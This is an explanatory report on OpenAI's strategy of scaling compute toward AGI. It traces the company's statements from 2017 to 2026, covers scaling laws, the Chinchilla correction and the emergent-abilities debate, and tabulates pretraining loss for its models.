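# OpenAI's strategy of scaling toward AGI, and how critics assess it

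## What has OpenAI said its strategy is?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It became widely known in late 2022, when it launched the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and since about 2017 it has pursued AGI mainly by training increasingly large models with more computing power. It releases models along the way so that the public uses one generation before the next arrives. OpenAI has described this plan in several documents since 2018, and the wording has changed enough that a statement's date often matters as much as its content.

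### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given "water freezes at zero degrees", a good model puts most of its probability on "Celsius" and almost none on "banana". The model calculates these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

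Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Software feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens of prose and code. The model picks up whatever helps it predict, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody wrote in. For this reason, OpenAI's chief scientist described AI as "grown more than designed" in the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

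Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (roughly, single additions and multiplications). It rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. In a standard design, doubling both requires about four times as much compute.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to change its behaviour and skills. They may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

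In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post of November 2026, Pachocki gave what he called a simplified view of the process, in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning to draw out abilities the model already has. His claim that most of the intelligence comes from pretraining, and that the later techniques mainly harness it, is contestable. Pachocki conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without making it any better at prediction, so the roles of the stages are less distinct than his summary suggests.

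OpenAI's plan is often described as going "step by step", a phrase that covers two separate policies. One is scaling, which means giving each major model more compute than the last. The other is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models and adjusting to what OpenAI learns from their use. A laboratory could do either without the other. For example, it could scale in private for a decade and release only the final model, or it could release a new version every month without training on more compute. So a critic who shows that larger models will stop improving has not shown whether early release is wise, and vice versa.

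### The turn to compute

OpenAI did not start out with a scaling strategy. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, told Elon Musk by email that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that big computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than top people. OpenAI (2024) published this email and several later ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during Musk's lawsuit against it. The company chose which emails to include, and it wanted to show that it really needed money and that Musk had known this. Even so, the emails are the best evidence of what its researchers thought at the time.

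By June 2017 Sutskever's emphasis had reversed, and he told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Part of the reason was technical. Large clusters had once been useful only for running many small experiments at once, which gave rich companies little advantage over a university laboratory. Engineers had since learned to join hundreds of processors together for one experiment, a hundred times bigger than a single machine could run in similar time. The other part was OpenAI's experience with Dota 2, a competitive video game. Its program for the one-against-one version already used more than a thousand processor cores per experiment, and the five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs (the chips that do most of the computation in training) within one or two months.

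A month later, Sutskever made the argument at length, comparing the role of computers in AGI research to that of particle accelerators in physics. An accelerator does not produce a theory by itself, but physicists have no chance of finding the right one if their accelerator is too small. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, including how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another and how it could adapt to situations unlike its training. But judging from history, he expected researchers to find the algorithms if they had enough hardware to run each relevant experiment in seven to ten days. He proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and increasing spending exponentially every year after that. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough for AGI.

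Some of this proved wrong. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, but it was not. He also expected the decisive algorithm to come from programs competing with one another in simulated worlds, but OpenAI's largest advances came from predicting text. OpenAI remained committed to compute after the research programme that first prompted that commitment had ended.

Pachocki's 2026 account broadly matches the emails. He too put the change around 2017, and traced it to steady returns from scaling in several projects at once: self-play (where a program improves by playing against itself), robotics, and an early language model that led to the GPT series. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned and focused its research on a few directions that scaled well. Pachocki said the change was also strategic, because he and his colleagues believed it was the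 only way to stay at the frontier and so have any influence on how AGI affected the world.

It also increased how much money the company needed. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the founders first planned to raise $100 million in total, but after working out in 2017 how much compute AGI might take, they concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year.

### From the Charter to *Reflections*

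OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, remains the usual reference for what the company means by AGI. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without thinking as people do, but not if it needed constant direction. The definition includes no test, and "most" is imprecise, so two people who accept it can still disagree about whether a system qualifies.

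OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter contains no technical plan.

The scaling strategy became explicit in 2019. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company that could take investors' money. It said the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power "in addition to algorithmic innovations", and that it had decided to scale much faster than it first intended. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) said the two companies would develop a computing platform "which will scale to AGI".

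The fullest early statement of iterative deployment is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, about three months after the launch of ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI committed to releasing successively more powerful systems and gaining experience with each, because it thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. It described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and loosened its definition of AGI to systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI was less confident in this post than in much of what it said later. It acknowledged that its progress "could hit a wall" and suggested that the most advanced developers might eventually need to agree to limit the growth of training compute. The next month, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as the latest milestone in its effort to scale up deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

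Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, writing that OpenAI was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He added that the company was already beginning to aim past AGI, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most kinds of intellectual work. He did not describe the method or give a date for AGI, but he predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025.

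Pachocki's later essay suggests where some of the confidence came from. In mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that persuaded him OpenAI could scale the training of reasoning models, and by the time Altman wrote, such models were on sale. But the claim is hard to check because it depends on what "traditionally understood" means, and, as Time pointed out in its report on the post, no definition of AGI is universally accepted. OpenAI itself may have been using more than one. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* relayed a report by The Information that the company's contract with Microsoft added to the Charter's definition a requirement that the system generate at least $100 billion in profit.

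### One moment or many

In March 2025 OpenAI said in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had changed its view of how AGI would arrive. It had expected a single moment when AI systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the older view, it made sense to treat current models with more caution than they seem to need, as practice for that moment. Under the newer view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one.

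The date of this change is open to dispute. OpenAI had used almost the same language about a continuum two years before its 2025 statement. The statement also gave GPT-2, the 2019 language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse, as an example of the older thinking. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder summarised his view as being that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment. Altman (2026) partly supported this account in *Our principles*, calling the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but crediting the episode with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. OpenAI therefore probably adopted the idea of continuous progress well before 2025 and expressed it more sharply in that year's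 statement.

### The automated researcher

From late 2025, OpenAI's statements turn towards a more specific target, AI that does AI research. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote that existing systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028. It called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

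Altman's *Our principles*, from April 2026, is mostly about who should benefit. Its five headings are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman discussed scaling under prosperity, where he acknowledged that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird" but defended it as the way to make AI cheap and plentiful enough for everyone. He also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival developers on serious safety problems before going further.

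Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster scientific and economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. They wrote that OpenAI had been through a research phase and a product phase and was beginning a third, making advanced AI abundant and affordable.

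Pachocki repeated the three goals in September 2026 and called the first by far the most urgent. He now described it as building the automated researcher, working with it on alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend and value), and keeping people in the loop of self-improvement. He called automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute" and gave the same reason for it as for the 2017 turn, that OpenAI sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that this did not make greatly accelerating research the right choice for the whole field.

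OpenAI was still short of its goal, by its own figures from the same week. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work researchers handed over.

### What held and what moved

Since 2018, OpenAI has kept the same mission, the belief that compute drives progress, and the argument that it must be at the frontier to have influence. But its description of AGI has changed a good deal. OpenAI first described AGI as an economic threshold, then as a point on a continuum, and by June 2026 also as something every person might have for personal use. It has also widened what it scales, from game-playing programs to pretraining on text, then to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and now to research itself. Its language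 about slowing down has become more urgent, from a hypothetical in 2023 to Pachocki's view in 2026 that voluntary slowdowns should become commonplace.

OpenAI does not claim in any of these documents that size alone is enough, although critics sometimes attribute that view to the company. Sutskever listed missing ideas in 2017, and OpenAI credited new algorithms alongside computing power in its 2019 announcement. The company came closest to the cruder view in a funding announcement, where it wrote that "more compute drives more intelligent models". Pachocki acknowledged the ingenuity behind new algorithms but saw them largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", since researchers with more compute tend to make more algorithmic progress. This position is harder to refute than the claim that size alone is enough. If sceptics point out that today's models lack some ability, OpenAI can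 answer that larger experiments will turn up the missing method, as it believes they have before, so sceptics must also argue that they won't.

Critics disagree about whether the strategy will work. Some researchers think that no amount of compute, even with the improvements found along the way, will make language models generally intelligent. Others expect the strategy to succeed, or think success likely enough to plan for, and ask whether anyone will be able to control the result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has moved close to these critics on the question of control. He wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

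## How does more compute make a model more capable?

OpenAI had committed to scaling up compute by 2017, but its researchers did not publish formulas for how more compute improves a model until January 2020. The formulas predict how well a model will guess the next token, and developers still use later versions of them to plan training runs. They are much less useful for predicting which skills a model will gain. They also don't cover training models to reason or letting them reason for longer, both of which OpenAI has used compute for since 2024.

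### Loss and perplexity

To score a model, developers give it text that it did not train on and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. Each token's score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The score is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. The average score over all the tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in units called nats.

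If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of one half and one quarter, it scores 0.69 on the first and 1.39 on the second, and its loss is the average, 1.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. Here the perplexity is about 2.83, which means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

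A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on and how that text is split into tokens. Code, for instance, is more predictable than conversation, so a model can have a much lower loss on code.

### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT series. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell along a power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and compute), provided the other two were not holding the model back. Under a power law, every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor:

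- Parameters have an exponent of about 0.076, so doubling them cuts loss by about 5%.
- Data has an exponent of about 0.095, so doubling it cuts loss by about 6%.
- Compute has an exponent of about 0.050, so doubling it cuts loss by about 3%, if the developer divides it well between size and data.

The shape of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. This made scaling an attractive strategy, because a developer could expect a better model from a larger budget without first inventing a better design.

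Training compute is easy to estimate. To process one token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP).

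Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Using ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The improvement is reliable, but each further 11% cut needs ten times as much compute as the one before.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that large models learn more from each token than small ones do, and concluded that most extra compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five and a half times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Other laboratories built models in much the same way. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

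### The Chinchilla correction

This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it took less compute to run.

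Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss for shorter training, the learning rate was still too high and the loss was higher than it needed to be. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

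Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" could end in thousands of ways. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

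Their estimates of the constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original team later confirmed that the main cause was its fitting software, which had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best answer. Rounding one exponent in the published paper also made the fit worse.

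| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the 20 used for Chinchilla and the estimate of about 20 from the DeepMind team's two other methods. The correction removed this contradiction and did not change the advice to scale parameters and data together. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an independent check that also found that the original team had greatly overstated its precision, but that its main finding holds.

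The ratio stays near 20 because α and β are almost equal. At the best split, adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss as much as adding 1% more tokens, since otherwise the developer would gain by moving compute from one to the other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows when the exponents are nearly equal. But the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects hundreds of millions of users may do better with a smaller model trained on far more text, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

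### What the irreducible term changes

Kaplan and colleagues' formula omits E, although they acknowledged that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Including E changes the worked example considerably. With the corrected constants, the formula that includes E gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. E accounts for about 92% of that loss, and more compute can reduce only the remaining 0.16.

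That remainder shrinks faster than it would under the 2020 exponent. With the best split between model size and data, it falls as compute to the power −0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it and fifty times removes half. But a third of 0.16 is less than 3% of the total loss, compared with 11% in the simpler example. No amount of compute would halve the total, because E alone is more than half of it.

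The 3% cut in loss applies to every token. It is worth about 0.05 nats per token here, or about 5 nats over a passage of 100 tokens, so the larger model gives the correct passage nearly 200 times the probability that the smaller one does. This is one reason small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can write. In the OpenAI post of November 2026, Pachocki wrote that nobody knows the floor for the company's own test data, and that as models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but he gave no measurement to support it.

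Developers also need the formula to predict the results of runs larger than the ones they fitted it to, and it does this less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described DeepMind's full dataset well. When fitted only to the smaller runs, however, the formula predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

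The reliability of a scaling law also depends on how carefully developers train the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They could not recover a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations, but they found an accurate one with 256. So the smooth curve describes how models improve with compute when a team tunes them well, and a careless team may not see it.

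There is still no settled theory of why cross-entropy follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason as unclear. Confidence that the trend will continue therefore rests mostly on how long it has held.

### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of predicting a large model's loss from much smaller models. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where c corresponds to E, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results from it, and GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code was very close to the prediction. A laboratory can train a model this large only once, so an early warning that something has gone wrong is very useful.

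OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding skill on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model passes if its code works. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method works only if the smaller models solve each problem at least occasionally, so it cannot forecast a skill they lack entirely.

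Other skills did not follow the trend. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, and extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

The demonstration is good evidence that loss was predictable within OpenAI's training process. Outsiders cannot repeat it because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute. OpenAI also chose which predictions to publish.

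### Smooth loss, uneven skills

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many more cases like Hindsight Neglect, in which small models' scores did not reliably predict those of large ones. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with thirty to fifty times as much compute did much better.

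Wei and colleagues also discuss Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given only one example. Its developers suspected the design and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about eight times as much compute, so the architecture was not at fault. This does not mean that more compute will produce every missing skill. The same researchers listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of the time did no better than chance.

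In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is correct, and the model has the same independent probability of getting each token right, its probability of a perfect answer is that number raised to the power of the number of tokens.

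| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Perfect 5-token answer | Perfect 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 82% |

The first column rises steadily, but the last stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not really independent, but the pattern resembled the published jumps. They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

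Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six of their tasks was improving while accuracy stayed flat. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed those jumps to scoring too, because a multiple-choice mark goes from zero to one when the model gives the right option the highest probability. On the tasks where they replaced that mark with a score based on the model's probabilities, the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

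Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted skills against pretraining loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, performance improved only after loss fell below a threshold, even under a continuous score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on and others did not, with few in between, and the two clusters remained under a continuous score. If this also happens in large models, scale might help partly by making a training run more likely to produce a model with the skill. As of November 2026, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all.

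The dispute matters less for anyone planning around future models than its length suggests. People often need a whole answer to be right, as with a proof, where one false step makes the whole thing invalid, so usefulness can jump even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues does offer a better chance of predicting the jump if someone measures those probabilities on the right test beforehand, but it doesn't help with an ability nobody has thought to test. Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which levels of perplexity.

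### Can anyone forecast skills now?

Researchers have since made some progress, for example by forecasting a model's abilities from its loss instead of its compute. Lourie and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, provided they trained on the same data. That condition is strict, since developers change their data between generations. Lourie and colleagues also cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

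*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another approach, which uses a neural network instead of one formula for every task. The network predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. It can handle tasks where scores level off or fall with scale, but it needs earlier scores on the same task.

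Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks to estimate how well the best models perform after post-training, given their pretraining compute. As the logarithm of compute increased, top scores rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. For four benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period also described those released in the next. For difficult mathematics it did not, because newer models kept beating older ones with the same pretraining compute.

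These forecasts are useful for known tests and models of familiar sizes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so a laboratory cannot use their result to predict how a model ten times larger than any before it will perform. The mathematics result also shows that pretraining compute was no longer an adequate measure of how much work went into a model.

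### Training models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and reported that its performance improved with more compute, both for reinforcement learning during training and for reasoning through each question. This was the first public presentation of both methods as ways to scale, although the ideas behind them are older.

For each token, a model passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, so it does about as much calculation to produce "the" as to produce the answer to a hard sum. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem requiring many steps in sequence might need a network with at least as many layers. A chain of thought offers a way around this because each intermediate result the model writes becomes part of its input, which passes through the whole stack again for the next step.

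Two examples in their survey show how much harder a task can be when a model must answer in one go. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10^23 FLOP before it could add or subtract four- or five-digit numbers directly. Training models to write out their working improved eight-digit addition in a model with only 40 million parameters and less than a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The comparison is uneven, because the small model was trained on this kind of addition and GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt.

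At first, developers got chains of thought just by asking for them, and this helped only with large models. In the LaMDA family, asking for a chain of thought beat asking for the answer directly only at around 10^23 FLOP of training compute. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 was good enough at producing chains of thought that OpenAI decided to train the skill directly.

OpenAI did not publish o1's full training method, but the general approach is well known. Developers collect problems with answers that software can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem. A grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely. After many rounds, the model more often uses steps that lead to correct answers,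 such as checking its work or abandoning an approach that isn't working, without needing people to write out the reasoning for it to copy. More compute lets developers train the model on more problems, with more and longer attempts at each.

The gains from this training bear on Pachocki's view that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. Some evidence supports him. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after post-training, though that was before it trained models to reason in this way. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for tests of knowledge, where models fresh from pretraining came close to the best post-trained scores, but in mathematics those models fell well short. They may have had the mathematical ability in a form that was hard to reach, but after post-training, users have a model that can solve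 the problem.

### Thinking for longer

A developer can also use more compute after training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model of Chinchilla's size uses about 3 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 200-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about fifty times as much. Around 400 million answers with that much reasoning would use as much compute as Chinchilla's training run, and a popular product could produce that many quickly. A developer can therefore use far more compute on a few hard questions without running a larger model on every easy one.

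The extra compute can go into a single long chain of thought or into many separate attempts. Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that many studies of separate attempts count a question as solved if any one of, say, 100 answers is correct. If a model has a 5% chance of being right on each independent attempt, at least one of the 100 answers will be right more than 99% of the time. But the user receives only one answer, and if the system picks it at random, it still has a 5% chance of being correct.

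The value of extra attempts then depends on how well the system can recognise a good answer. It can run tests on a program, and software can check each line of a formal proof. There may be no such check for a business plan or a medical opinion, so extra attempts may be worth little. Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit, because a grader that cannot distinguish good work from bad cannot reward the right chain of thought. Both methods therefore help most clearly in mathematics and programming. It is much less certain how far the gains spread to work that is harder to check, and no formula comparable to the pretraining laws predicts this.

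## What did each step of scaling produce?

For years OpenAI published almost nothing about how well its models predicted text, so outsiders judged each generation by what it could do. That changed on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* included a chart of pretraining loss for the company's base models (models fresh from pretraining) since GPT-3.5. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, loss hardly changed while the finished models became much more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again.

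### The record from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Training compute (FLOP) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | not comparable | roughly 10^21 | Coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | not comparable | 3 × 10^23 | Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 0.99 | roughly 3 × 10^24 | Fluent conversation |
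| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | roughly 2 × 10^25 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| o1 | September 2024 | – | – | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | close to GPT-5.5 | more than GPT-5 | A much larger base model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | less than GPT-4.5 | Quick answers and long reasoning in one product |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | – | Professional work and long-running agents |
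| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 | February to mid-2026 | falling to about 0.82 | – | Renewed gains in pretraining |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by November 2026 | probably about 0.76 | – | Probably the first base model behind solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Internal model | unreleased | reportedly 0.73 | – | – |

GPT-3's compute can be calculated from its published size and the amount of text it was trained on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the figures for GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also estimated that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5. OpenAI has not published compute figures for any of its main models since GPT-3.

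The sources for the log-perplexities also vary in quality. Pachocki's text for OpenAI gives only three values, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76. The 0.73 comes from press reports. The descriptions of GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from the newsletter thezvi, where Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read them off the chart, and the value for GPT-5.6 comes from a comparison by Microsoft. Pachocki did not name the model at 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) inferred from the chart's labels that it was GPT-6.2 or an internal model with the same pretraining.

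The early rows fit the scaling strategy well. GPT-3 used more than a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each used several times as much as the model before. Each of the three brought an ability that its predecessor lacked or barely had. The pattern breaks down after GPT-4. The next big change, o1, came from a new kind of training, and GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than the model released six months earlier, despite its higher version number.

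### What the scores mean

A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 sounds small. It is easier to interpret after conversion to perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the chart's measure using natural logarithms, which gives these values:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
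|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 (the mathematics model) | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.73 (the internal model) | 2.08 | 48% |

The last column shows the probability a model would have to give every correct token to get the same score. Real models give some correct tokens much higher probabilities than others. Much of a program is predictable, such as a closing bracket or the second use of a variable's name, and even GPT-3.5 presumably gave those tokens probabilities close to 1. Later models must have improved mostly on harder tokens, such as which function to call next.

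The gap between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 is 0.15 nats per token. Over 100 tokens, or perhaps a dozen lines of code, that adds up to 15 nats, so the later model assigns the correct code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. The same calculation for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a factor of about three thousand.

### 2023 to 2025: progress after pretraining

GPT-5.2 came out 33 months after GPT-4. Mowshowitz saw little difference between the two on the chart and concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that time was almost entirely in post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But by OpenAI's account, the finished products were very different. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) claimed that the model outperformed industry professionals on GDPval, a collection of well-specified tasks from many occupations, something GPT-4 could not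 do.

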